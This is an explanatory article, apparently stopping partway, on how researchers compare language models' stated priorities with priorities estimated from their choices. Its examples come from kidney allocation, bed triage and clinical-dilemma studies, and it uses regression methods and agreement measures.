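# Whether a Language Model's Stated Priorities Predict Its Choices

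## What is compared, and how priorities are estimated from choices

Researchers can ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, what matters in a decision and how much. The answer is the model's stated priority, which may be a score, a weight, a ranking or a named reason. Researchers can also have the model choose in a series of cases and, with enough choices, estimate an implied priority from the choices alone. Economists and psychologists studied whether people's stated and implied priorities agree long before anyone studied this in language models. Much of the research concerns patients, because a scarce bed or organ forces a trade-off between things that nearly everyone thinks matter.

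For example, a model might have to choose which of two patients gets the one free bed. When asked for its priorities, it gives weights of 0.5 to urgency, 0.3 to expected benefit and 0.2 to waiting time. These are attributes, or features on which the options differ, and each patient has a score out of ten for each. Patient A has 8 for urgency, 4 for benefit and 5 for waiting time. Patient B has 5, 9 and 3. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 6.2 for A and 5.8 for B, so the stated weights favour A, but the model picks B.

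The choice of B does not show that the model puts benefit first. Weights of 0.3 for urgency, 0.5 for benefit and 0.2 for waiting would produce that choice, giving A 5.4 and B 6.6, but so would many other weights. Patient A leads by three marks on urgency and two on waiting, and trails by five on benefit, so B wins whenever five times the benefit weight exceeds three times the urgency weight plus twice the waiting weight. Weights of 0.5, 0.36 and 0.14 are enough, giving A 6.14 and B 6.16. These express nearly the same priorities as the stated weights, with the criteria in the same order and no weight changed by more than 0.06.

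The weights may not have changed. Language models usually sample their output from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. If a lead of 0.4 in the totals gives A a 60% chance of being picked, as it does under the formula introduced below, a model that follows its stated weights will still pick B four times in ten. The model may also favour whichever patient comes second in the prompt. In a forced choice, where the question allows only one of two options, it has to pick one even if it is completely indifferent. Earlier work on how people choose between kidney patients had dealt with strict preferences, whereas the experiments in *Indecision Modeling* (2020) examine indecision.

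People also give inconsistent answers to the same question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed participants the same pairs of fictional kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. Participants almost never switched their choice on pairs where nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, but on controversial pairs they switched about 10–18% of the time on average. In a larger study with 404 participants, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found switching rates of 6–20%, with more switching on pairs that contained more trade-offs. So even a perfectly accurate account of someone's priorities would sometimes fail to predict an individual answer, most often in close cases, where priorities decide the choice.

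### Stated and revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring what consumers prefer from what they buy, since nobody could measure the satisfaction they were supposed to be maximising. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences, and contrast them with stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. The two can differ because people answering a survey tend to describe their ideals or say what sounds respectable, while their purchases are limited by their budget and situation.

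*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies the distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models. It defines a model's stated preference as the principle the model favours when asked a general question without context, and its revealed preference as the principle behind its choice in a concrete scenario. It calls a difference between the two a deviation. The distinction does not fit models perfectly, because a model neither loses nor gains anything by its choice, and researchers still dispute whether hypothetical choices count as revealed preferences.

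The closest human counterpart to the bed example is research on how the public thinks software should allocate scarce donor kidneys. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used both kinds of question. They first asked 100 people to name four attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account, and four that it ought not. Among the attributes that ought to count, people named age 80 times, health behaviour such as drinking 53 times, and general health unrelated to the kidneys 44 times. They then asked a new group of 289 people to choose who should receive a kidney in each of the 28 pairings of eight fictional patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem.

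The attributes ranked in the same order by their effect on choices as by how many people mentioned them. Being 70 reduced support for a patient the most, followed by heavy drinking and then cancer in remission. The agreement is loose, because different people answered the two surveys, the first questionnaire gave age as an example, and the number of people who mention an attribute does not measure how much weight they give it.

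Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public while they chose between patients, for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Four of them handled hard cases by giving each patient points. One participant gave patient A three points, for having dependents, gaining more years of life and being of normal weight, and gave patient B two, for expected working hours and time on the waiting list. The participant said that dependents and years of life counted for more, and chose A. This method is close to the weighted sum in the bed example.

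The interviewers later showed all the participants descriptions of five decision strategies, and many picked "assign weights and add them up" as the best match to their own. When pressed for the weights, though, they could only say that one thing mattered more than another. If a model outputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on request, its answer is more precise than theirs, but the precision alone is no evidence that the numbers describe how it chooses.

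### From many choices to weights

Estimating the three weights requires many different pairs of patients, in which some attributes favor one patient and some favor the other. Asking about the same pair a hundred times would show how often the model picks A in that case, but that single frequency is not enough to determine three weights.

The simplest tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that treats every comparison as a contest between two players. Each profile *i* gets a score *p*, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

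P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with three patients and 100 answers for each pair. Respondents pick *a* over *b* 63 times, *a* over *c* 72 times, and *b* over *c* 58 times. If *a* has a score of 1.00, the best-fitting scores for *b* and *c* are 0.57 and 0.40. These scores predict probabilities of 0.64, 0.71 and 0.59 for the three pairs. The match is close but not exact, because two free scores must fit three frequencies. The model assumes that the odds of *a* over *b* times the odds of *b* over *c* equal the odds of *a* over *c*. In the example, that product implies a probability of 0.70 for *a* over *c*, while the observed frequency was 0.72.

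In the real survey, the 30-year-old who drank rarely and had no other illness scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The formula then gives the first patient an 81% chance of being the one a respondent picks. A score measures how reliably people choose one profile over another, so a slight preference that everyone shares produces the same score as a strong one. The paper warns against concluding from these scores that people think the first life is worth four times the second. In a follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) pointed out that a single set of scores pooled across respondents would always rank one profile above another, even though some respondents had chosen the other way. A researcher who pools a language model's answers across differently worded prompts runs the same risk.

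Profile scores still aren't attribute weights. To get those, let the logarithm of each profile's score be a weighted sum of its attributes. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns into a logistic regression, the standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several measured quantities:

logit P(A) = b0 + sum of b_f × d_f

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A, P(A) / (1 − P(A)). On the right, d_f is the difference between A and B on attribute *f*, and b_f is the attribute weight, which measures how strongly a one-step difference affects the decision. The constant b0 measures any tendency to choose the option labelled A regardless of its attributes. If b0 were 0.4, the model would choose the patient labelled A about 60% of the time when the two patients were identical.

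In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each described by four attributes at a low, medium or high level. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model was told to choose the one that best improved a patient's outcome over five years. They coded the levels as −1, 0 and 1, and kept only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute, so that every question involved a trade-off. Each pair appeared in two attribute orders and with the labels A and B swapped, and the model answered each version three times. The 400 pairs therefore gave 4,800 answers per model for each type of option. They kept another 100 pairs out of the estimation to test its predictions.

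Some studies ask a model to score options instead of choosing between them. Its priorities can then be estimated with ordinary least squares, the common form of linear regression. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) applied this method to the scores that Google's Gemini 2.0 gave to job candidates. A weighted sum of candidate attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Other priorities are not weights on attributes. In diagnosis, the quantity of interest may be how bad a missed emergency is relative to a false alarm, which can be inferred from the probability threshold at which a model acts.

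Implied and stated weights must be on a common scale before they can be compared. Regression weights do not add up to one, and they all grow when a model chooses more consistently. Dividing each weight by their total removes that effect. But weights also depend on units. The weight on a month of waiting is a twelfth of the weight on a year of waiting, even though the priorities are the same. A stated weight of 0.2 for waiting time is therefore ambiguous unless the question specified the scale.

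### Finding the attribute behind one choice

Suppose the regression gives weights of 0.6 for urgency and 1.0 for expected benefit, and b0 is zero. Patient A has high urgency and patient B has low urgency, a difference of +2. A has medium expected benefit and B has high, a difference of −1. Urgency contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the log-odds of choosing A, and benefit contributes 1.0 × −1 = −1.0, for a total of 0.2. Converting this to a probability gives P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or about 0.55, so the language model should choose A about 55% of the time.

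The driver of a choice is the attribute that, by the fitted weights, most supported the option chosen. Here the predicted choice is A and its driver is urgency, even though benefit has the larger weight. A model could therefore correctly answer "benefit" when asked what matters most in general and "urgency" when asked what decided this case. Comparing the second answer with the general weights would wrongly suggest a contradiction. The driver also depends on whether the predicted or the actual choice is used. In the 45 cases out of 100 in which the model chooses B, the driver of the actual choice is benefit. Freedman and Toni use the predicted choice for their main comparison and the actual choice for some of the finer analyses.

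They also compute a margin, the gap between the largest and second-largest contributions to the chosen side, with contributions against that side counting as negative. For patient A the margin is 1.2 − (−1.0) = 2.2, which is wide even though the choice is close to a coin toss. Adding waiting time, with a weight of 0.5 and a difference of +2, contributes another 1.0 in favour of A, which raises P(A) to 0.77 but shrinks the margin to 0.2. The choice is now easier to predict, although it is harder to tell which attribute mattered most. When two attributes contribute almost equally to the same choice, a model that names the second-largest as its main reason has made a small mistake at most.

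All of this assumes that a decision is a sum of separate contributions, which the kidney interviews give some reason to doubt. Half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because losing a parent was enormous suffering whether it happened to one child or two. Two others counted dependents only if the children or the patient were young. A regression on differences cannot represent either rule, because it has to treat the step from no children to one as equal to the step from one to two. If a language model chose by such a rule and reported it correctly, the error would be in the regression. Freedman and Toni guard against this by refitting their data with two alternative behavioural models, and their main results held. The more general safeguard is to check whether the fitted weights predict choices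 that were not used to fit them.

### Measures of agreement

Researchers compare stated and implied priorities with four main measures: the correlation between the two sets of weights, the correlation between their rankings, the share of cases in which the named reason matches the driver, and the share of held-out choices that the weights predict. Any of these can be high even when there is a fairly serious mismatch. The table shows the stated weights from the bed example (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) beside three invented sets of implied weights. It also includes a second pair of patients, C (marks of 7, 3 and 3) and D (3, 6 and 6). The stated weights favour A in the first pair and C in the second.

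| Implied weights (urgency, benefit, waiting) | Correlation with stated weights | Rank correlation | A or B | C or D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.5 | B | D |
| 0.50, 0.36, 0.14 | 0.95 | 1.0 | B | C |
| 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.0 | A | D |

The weights in the last row correlate perfectly with the model's stated weights, even though they are nearly equal and the stated weights give urgency half the total. Correlation measures only whether the two sets of weights rise and fall together, not how widely the weights in each set are spread, so it misses a large error in the model's description of itself. The choice between C and D reveals this error. Rank correlation discards even more information because it uses only the order of the weights. With three attributes it can take just four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), so a single swap between neighbours changes it a lot,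 and an average over a handful of models means little.

Agreement on the driver relates more closely to individual decisions. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, the models named the attribute that mattered most along with each choice, and the answer matched the driver in 61.0% of cases. When the models separately scored how decisive each attribute was, the figure was 61.3%. Blind guessing among four attributes would match 25% of the time, but guessing after seeing the options would do better. Anyone who can see them will name an attribute on which the chosen option is better, and if there are two of those, picking one at random will be right half the time. A model that always named the most popular attribute might also do well without considering the case.

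Near-ties between attributes, by contrast, inflate the apparent mismatch. The named attribute differed from the one that drove the actual choice in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest margins, and in 11.0% of cases in the quarter with the largest. So a good part of the apparent mismatch comes from close cases, where the regression is less reliable at identifying which attribute drove the choice. The 11.0% is harder to explain this way because the margins there are large.

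Weights can also be tested by how well they predict held-out choices, but the result means different things for estimated and stated weights. The weights that Freedman and Toni estimated predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new pairs, which shows that the regression describes the models well. Testing whether the models describe themselves well would require putting their stated weights into the formula and counting the correct predictions. A fair amount of the regression's accuracy can be matched without knowing a model's particular priorities. Giving every attribute equal weight was 11% less accurate than the regression, and counting the attributes on which each option was better was 17% less accurate. Accuracy is also limited by the model's own consistency. Across reorderings and repeats of the same problem, two answers from the same model agreed only about 73% of the time, and no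 set of weights can predict variation unrelated to the attributes. Human data show the same limit. In Keswani and colleagues' study of repeated sessions, prediction errors were 5 to 16 percentage points higher, depending on the method, for participants whose answers and fitted weights shifted over time than for those whose answers and weights held steady.

### Three claims about a self-report

"The model knows its priorities" can mean that its report predicts its choices, that the report correctly identifies what caused them, or that the report comes from privileged access, meaning information the model has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. Discussions of the subject often switch between these meanings, although each requires different evidence.

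Predicting choices is the least demanding test of a model's stated priorities. A model might say urgency matters most in allocating hospital beds because most writing on the subject says so, and pick urgent patients because it absorbed the same writing. Its report will then predict its choices, but a guess by a nurse who has never used the model will predict them too. Such a report may be enough for an auditor who only wants to forecast what the model will do.

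Identifying what caused a model's choices is harder than predicting them, because attributes are often correlated in ordinary records. If the patients who have waited longest also tend to be the sickest, a model that responds only to waiting time will appear to respond to urgency. A report of "urgency" would then predict most of its choices but be wrong about why it made them. Experimenters remove the correlation by setting each attribute at random, independently of the others. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* used a design of this kind, so each of its coefficients can be read as the causal effect of an attribute on the score. However, each coefficient is an average over many candidates. To find out what affected a particular choice, an experimenter has to remove or equalise an attribute in that case and ask the model again, a procedure called occlusion. Freedman and Toni are careful to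 describe their regression as an operational reconstruction, not as direct access to the truth about the model.

A model can name the true cause of its choices without showing any privileged access to it. If efficacy drives most choices between drugs, anyone who answers "efficacy" will usually be right, including the model. Freedman and Toni ran a control in which one of the four drug attributes was irrelevant, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named the irrelevant attribute as their main reason in only 0.2–0.3% of cases, and the regression identified it as the driver in 1.1–1.6%. This shows that the models were not naming attributes at random, but someone who had never seen their choices would also have ruled out an attribute like packaging symmetry.

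Testing whether a model knows its own priorities requires priorities that common sense would not suggest and a comparison with a model that was not trained to have them. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes such an experiment. The experimenters trained models to choose according to weights the experimenters had set, ran a logistic regression on 5,000 choices to confirm what the models had learned, and then asked the models to report the weights. The prompts presented a decision but did not let the models output a choice, so they could not infer the weights from a new choice. The experimenters also put the same questions to the original models, which had not had the training. If the original models' answers had matched the learned weights equally well, the trained models' reports could have come from general knowledge rather than self-knowledge.

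A failure of stated priorities to predict choices is just as ambiguous. A model might have some access to how much weight it gives each consideration, but report it so noisily that an outside observer's regression predicts its choices better. An auditor should then use the regression for forecasts, but the model's poor predictions alone don't show that it lacks this access.

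## Allocation experiments: judging patients one by one and choosing between them

Researchers have asked models to judge patients competing for a kidney or a treatment slot by rating one patient, picking one of two, ranking a whole waiting list or splitting 100% between the candidates. The answers from these formats do not always agree. Most of the experiments compare one kind of choice with another, or a model's choices with people's, without asking the model what ought to count. A disagreement in their results is by itself weak evidence about stated priorities.

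If a hospital asks a model about the same patients twice, it will most likely ask for scores and then a choice. Software might use the model to score each patient when the record arrives, and a doctor might later ask it which of two patients should get the bed. The scores and the choice can conflict even if the model gives each factor the same weight both times.

### Why a score and a choice can disagree

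Suppose a model scores patients out of ten for how much they would benefit from a transplant. It gives 8 to a 70-year-old who would gain nine years, because nine years is a lot at that age. It gives 6 to a 30-year-old who would gain 25 years, because many 30-year-olds would gain more. When the model sees both patients, it picks the 30-year-old. The model concealed nothing when it gave the scores. The prompt didn't name a comparison group, so the model had to supply one, and it used patients of the same age. When it chose, it compared the two patients with each other.

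Whole-number scores also hide small differences. If a model's weighing would put two patients at 7.6 and 8.4, both get an 8, but a forced choice separates them. A model that scores two patients equally and then picks the same one twenty times may therefore have a preference that the scale was too coarse to record. It may also have no preference and pick whichever patient comes first in the prompt. Swapping the patients' order distinguishes the two cases.

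Seeing both patients also changes which facts are useful. Eighteen months on a waiting list is hard to judge on its own, but it is clearly longer than six. Facts that are the same for both patients don't help choose between them. If both are critically ill, urgency raises both scores to 9, so the choice may depend on waiting time, which barely affected either score.

Rules can also limit which facts may count in a decision. A nurse may believe that a patient's drinking ruined his liver and also believe that this should not affect how she assigns beds. Her opinion of him would not predict her decision, and she could explain why. One of the experiments on language models involves this kind of case.

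### Blame and the kidney

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models stories about two patients who need the same kidney. The patients are alike except that patient B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly, any of which can damage the kidneys. The researchers tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 configurations in total, and ran each configuration ten times in every condition. They adapted the stories from a study of people so they could compare the models' answers with human ones.

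In the first set of stories, A has already received the kidney because of B's behaviour, and the model rates B's responsibility from 1 ("definitely no") to 5 ("definitely yes"). On average, models and people rated B almost equally responsible for the behaviour itself (4.43 and 4.42). The models rated B slightly less responsible than people did for the organ failure (3.76 against 3.94) and for missing out on the transplant (3.37 against 3.56).

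In the second set, B has now given up the habit, and the doctor expects B to recover as well and live as long as A. The model can give the kidney to A, give it to B or decide at random, and it then rates its agreement with four statements from 1 to 7. People gave the kidney to A 67.6% of the time, while the models decided at random in 82.6% of trials. In some stories B could have known about the risk and in others B could not, which had little effect on people's responses and a large effect on the models'.

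| | People, all conditions | Models, B knew the risk | Models, B could not easily have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to A | 67.6% | 24.2% | 7.5% |
| Deciding on B's behaviour would be unfair | 3.90 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| B was responsible for the behaviour | 5.95 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Missing out would be B's own fault | 4.84 | 3.82 | 1.45 |

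When B knew the risk, the models held B about as responsible as people did for both the habit and the kidney failure. Yet they gave A the kidney only about a third as often as people did. Hosseini and colleagues call this a judgment-consequence gap.

The responsibility ratings would have predicted the models' allocations badly, but they are not stated priorities. They are opinions about who caused the illness, and they leave open whether the cause should matter when a kidney becomes free. Ratings of the statement about unfairness do express a priority, and they predicted the direction of the allocations correctly. Across the three knowledge conditions, the models' average agreement with that statement was 5.61, while people were close to neutral at 3.90. The models thus rejected behaviour as a basis for the decision and mostly did not use it.

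One objection is that the models chose first and rated unfairness afterwards in the same reply, so they could have picked a rating to suit the choice. Hosseini and colleagues therefore asked every question again in a separate prompt with no history. The four ratings changed by a net of only 0.04 points, although individual shifts averaged 0.56 points and partly cancelled out. Random decisions were still the most common answer, but they fell from 83% to 64%. The drop means that the long conversation had exaggerated the pattern, although the researchers deny this.

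A version about hip replacements gives some independent support for the coherent reading. In this version, smoking raises the risk of infection after surgery but does not cause the illness, so a model could object to rewarding virtue and still prefer the non-smoker on medical grounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning chose at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial, but gave A the hip operation in 85% of trials. For DeepSeek V4 Pro without extended reasoning, the rate rose from 33% to 73%. Those two models account for much of the effect. Across all configurations, the rate rose only from 16.0% for kidneys to 23.3% for hips, which was not statistically significant.

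The models' explanations fit the same reading. In 279 trials from five configurations, the model rated B highly responsible but still decided at random. In 97% of these trials, its explanation acknowledged B's responsibility, then set it aside on grounds of fairness. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers classified the explanations mostly by keyword and because an explanation can give a respectable reason that had no effect on the choice.

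Other results don't fit a strict rule that blame must never affect care. The models chose A in 24.2% of trials when B, the smoker, knew the risk and in 7.5% when B could not easily have known, so blame evidently affects some models' choices. The ratings also reflected this exception, with average unfairness rising from 5.30 in the first case to 6.21 in the second.

Some of the randomising may also reflect reluctance to decide which patient loses out. In a follow-up with nine configurations, 79.3% of answers chose the third option when it was labelled "decide randomly", and 59.1% did when it was labelled "decline to choose". Declining does not give the patients equal chances, so a commitment to equal chances cannot explain those answers.

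Individual models could still be inconsistent. Llama 4 Scout gave A the kidney almost every time and never decided at random. Nearly all configurations rated behaviour-based allocation as unfair. If Llama 4 Scout did too, it applied a rule it had called unfair. GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to B in about 20% of trials, a choice that neither blame nor equal treatment justifies.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that the models are internally consistent but disagree with most people about who deserves what, a question on which ethicists have no consensus either. This is the better reading of the averages. They later call the same result a deficit in translating moral knowledge into action. That description implies that the models hold a view and fail to act on it, and the unfairness ratings in their study are evidence against this.

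### Picking one winner and ranking everyone

Two kinds of choice can disagree with each other even when a study collects no stated priorities. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used real records from the American kidney waiting list. The study matched each of 20 donated kidneys with 15 candidates, all compatible in blood type, height and weight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro each picked the best candidate in the Choose-One task and ranked all 15 in the Rank-All task. Each task presented every kidney 15 times, using three different candidate orders. The study ran the whole experiment twice, once with blood type, height and weight in the records and once without them.

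The researchers summarised the rankings with the Borda score from voting theory. The top candidate gets 14 points, the next 13, and so on down to zero, so the average over all candidates is always 7. With 300 candidates and 300 trials, a group the model neither favours nor disfavours should get about as many first picks as it has members. The table gives the average score and then the number of first picks for three groups.

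| Group (number of candidates) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (96), features removed | 7.78, 109 picks | 7.58, 107 picks | 6.99, 79 picks |
| Women (96), all features | 7.16, 93 picks | 7.14, 105 picks | 7.64, 98 picks |
| Hispanic (60), features removed | 7.39, 101 picks | 7.69, 106 picks | 8.09, 62 picks |
| Hispanic (60), all features | 8.07, 44 picks | 7.69, 59 picks | 7.34, 94 picks |
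| White (123), features removed | 6.38, 49 picks | 6.33, 54 picks | 6.94, 142 picks |
| White (123), all features | 6.30, 121 picks | 6.53, 120 picks | 6.51, 81 picks |

Some patterns persist across the tasks, while others reverse. GPT-4o ranked women above average and picked them more often than their share of the candidates, with or without the extra features. With all features present, Claude gave Hispanic candidates an average score of 8.07, the highest of any large ethnic group, but picked them first only 44 times, when 60 would have been proportionate. Adding the features barely changed Claude's average score for white candidates, but the number of times it picked them first rose from 49 to 121.

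A single set of priorities could produce these results, because an average over the whole ranking depends on every position, while a first pick depends only on the top one. A group whose members often come second, third or fourth will have a high average score but few first picks. For example, without the compatibility features, Claude placed the only American Indian candidate about third out of 15 on average but never picked them first.

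Chance could also explain Claude's reversal on Hispanic candidates. The shortfall is 16 picks, and each kidney accounts for 15, so a single case in which a Hispanic candidate narrowly lost every time would explain nearly all of it. Because these are real records, ethnicity may also correlate with waiting time, state of residence or age, so a group difference in the table does not isolate the weight a model gives to ethnicity.

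Murray and colleagues conclude that all three models ranked women and Asian candidates higher when the compatibility features were missing. Their averages contradict this for Gemini, whose score rose from 6.99 without the features to 7.64 with them for women, and from 5.96 to 8.25 for Asian candidates. The researchers did not ask the models to state their priorities. The responses often included unprompted statements that the model had relied on waiting time or distance from the donor, but the researchers did not estimate attribute weights that could confirm this.

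### When one attribute decides everything

A smaller set of controlled profiles makes it easier to see what drives the choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same 28 pairings of eight kidney patients that people had judged in the survey from the previous section. The patients differ in age (30 or 70), drinking and history of cancer. Each model simulated 30 participants. The experiment recorded only choices, so it can compare the models' choices with people's but not with the models' own stated priorities.

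All the models agreed with people on the two highest-ranked profiles and the two lowest-ranked. But people put age ahead of drinking, and many models did the reverse. Several models also chose by a single attribute whenever the patients differed on it. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the one who drank rarely. People were more flexible and might choose the 70-year-old if the younger patient both drank heavily and had had cancer.

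Such rigid choices reveal little about weights. Suppose a model must choose between a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. A model with weights of 0.55 for age, 0.25 for drinking and 0.20 for cancer chooses the 30-year-old, because 0.55 exceeds the other two weights' sum of 0.45. So does a model with weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. If both models always choose the patient with the higher total, they make identical choices in all 28 pairings. If a model that always favours the younger patient states a weight of 0.55 for age, no choice in this experiment could show whether the true weight is 0.55 or 0.90. Pairing patients aged 40 and 45 would be more informative than pairing patients aged 30 and 70, because the other attributes should outweigh age when the age difference is small enough.

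A simpler experiment in the same study shows why testing attributes one at a time can mislead. It used 14 pairs of patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents, and in nine pairs the patients differed in only one attribute. When only the number of dependents differed, GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more dependents, as most people did. When age and drinking differed too, these models disagreed with the human majority. Dependents may carry so little weight in the models' choices that they only break ties. Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, preferred patients with fewer dependents even in the simple pairs.

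Differences between the scenarios explain at least part of why models prefer light drinkers in the 28 pairings but don't penalise a patient for drinking in the blame experiment. In the pairings, heavy drinking might mean a worse chance of surviving with the new kidney. In the blame experiment, the doctor has ruled that out, leaving only culpability. A model that chooses by expected outcome and ignores blame could therefore favour the light drinker in the pairings and randomise in the blame experiment.

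The same explanation could account for a second contrast. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin to their 14 pairs, the models almost never used it, though people often did. Hosseini and colleagues' explanation is that age and dependents give a model an acceptable basis for choosing, while past misconduct alone does not. But the two studies also used different generations of models, with only Llama 3.3 70B in both, so the same models would need to do both tasks before we could tell how much of the contrast comes from the stories.

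Another result is hard to reconcile with a general rule against judging patients by what they deserve. In contested cases with more attributes, Dickerson and colleagues found that models often made no trade-off between a patient's serious crimes and either child dependents or drinking, even where people were willing to make one. A criminal record has no obvious bearing on how well a kidney works, so if it settled those choices, moral judgement of the patient determined who got treatment. These were older models making forced choices, so the result doesn't refute the coherent reading of the blame experiment, but it is a reason not to extend that reading to other kinds of misconduct.

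### Discussing both sides and always choosing one

Models often discuss competing considerations at length before making a recommendation. In *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tested how this discussion relates to the models' decisions. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, only some of which involve scarce resources, and had physicians edit and approve each one. Every dilemma offers two actions that serve different principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. One dilemma is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which protects the patient but overrides their wishes, or let them go. Twelve models answered each case ten times in free text, and 20 physicians answered once each.

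The models' answers usually covered both sides, mentioning an average of 86% of the principles at stake, with the two sides weighted equally. But they spent more sentences on the principles that favoured their own recommendation. The recommendations hardly varied. The median model made the same decision at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Rewording the ethically loaded sentences changed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original text. Reversing the values in those sentences changed 23%.

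A balanced discussion followed by a fixed decision doesn't necessarily mean that the model was insincere and had made up its mind beforehand, because fixed weights would produce the same pattern. In the regression from the previous section, a lead of 3 in log-odds gives the same choice about 95% of the time, whether the two sides contribute 3 and 0 or 10 and 7. In the second case, there is plenty to discuss on both sides.

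Chandak and colleagues contrast this regularity with the physicians, who in the median case disagreed about as much as a panel split 14 to 6. But this compares 20 people who each answered once with one model that answered ten times. A single physician might be nearly as consistent if asked repeatedly, since participants in the repeated kidney survey described earlier usually gave the same answers even on controversial pairs. The contrast matters for a hospital that would replace many physicians with one model, but it doesn't show that the model deliberates less than a physician does.

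The researchers estimated priorities from the decisions by labelling each action as promoting, violating or leaving alone each principle, and fitting a logistic regression to the differences between the two actions. They then converted the four weights into shares that sum to one. Autonomy's share was 44.4% in the physicians' pooled decisions. It was between 6.1% and 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, although all the models had high coverage of the competing principles. So a model's mention of autonomy is poor evidence that it gives autonomy much weight in its decisions.

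These shares are implied priorities, and the study includes no stated priorities to compare them with. A model might discuss autonomy in every answer and still correctly report, if asked, that autonomy ranks last. Stated weights would also need converting before any comparison, because the researchers calculated the shares with an exponential formula calibrated on simulated decision-makers. A stated weight of 0.10 for autonomy would not necessarily correspond to an estimated share of 10%.

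### Earlier answers in the conversation

Researchers who ask a model for a score and then a choice must decide whether it sees the score while choosing. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, show how much this decision can matter. They asked four models to split 100% between two patients according to how strongly they would prioritise each. In the closest version, treatment has an 85% chance of success for patient A and 82.5% for patient B. Success would give either patient about 20 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health), so the expected gain is 17 for A and 16.5 for B. The models were instructed to focus on clinical considerations.

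The researchers then asked again with one extra sentence, for instance that A has no dependents and B is a primary caregiver. They either kept the model's first answer in the conversation or started a new conversation with the same facts and the extra sentence. The caregiving sentence made GPT-5-mini recommend B 81 percentage points more often when its first answer was included, and 2.5 points more often in new conversations. For a sentence giving B a lower-income background, the increases were 64 and 2.5 points.

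Across four models and eight attributes, the shift towards B differed reliably between the two arrangements in 16 of 32 comparisons. In 11 of those 16, the shift was larger when the earlier answer was visible, and in the other five it was smaller. Four of those five came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which seemed to stick to its first answer when that answer was visible.

Gibson and colleagues suggest that most of the models over-interpreted the second question and treated the added fact as a sign of what mattered to the user. Their controls fit this explanation but don't prove it. Neither repeating the question unchanged nor adding the patients' case numbers produced a reliable shift. When the researchers gave the caregiving and similar attributes to A instead, the shifts tended to go towards A. In smaller trials, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not shift at all, even under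 the most favourable conditions.

In the same data, the models' ranking on sensitivity to caregiving depends on whether the measure is the shift in probability or the patient recommended. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest average shift in probability, but it crossed the 50% line to favour B in only 19% of runs, because in some conditions it had started well below that line. GPT-5-mini shifted less on average but crossed the line in 81% of runs.

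None of these five experiments has a model score two patients separately and then choose between them. The responsibility ratings come closest, but they cover only one patient and one issue. A direct test would put the scores and the choice in separate conversations, name the comparison group for the scores, allow ties, and show each pair in both orders. It would also have the model say which facts ought to count. If the choices contradicted the scores only when the two scores were within a point of each other, the likely reason would be coarse scoring. If the contradictions repeatedly involved the same attribute, such as smoking, that would suggest the model was following a rule about what may count. The model's answer about whether that attribute ought to count could confirm the rule or conflict with it.

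## Diagnosis and triage: the error costs a model reports and the ones it applies

Diagnosis and triage often involve a single patient, and nobody yet knows how ill that patient is, whereas kidney allocation ranks candidates who are all ill. Suppose a parent describes a child's symptoms to a chatbot, which has to recommend either going to the emergency department or waiting at home. The chatbot can miss an emergency or raise a false alarm. Its cost ratio is how bad it treats a missed emergency as being relative to a false alarm. This is simpler to check than a set of attribute weights, because it is a single number that a model can state on request and an observer can estimate from its decisions.

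### From a cost ratio to a threshold

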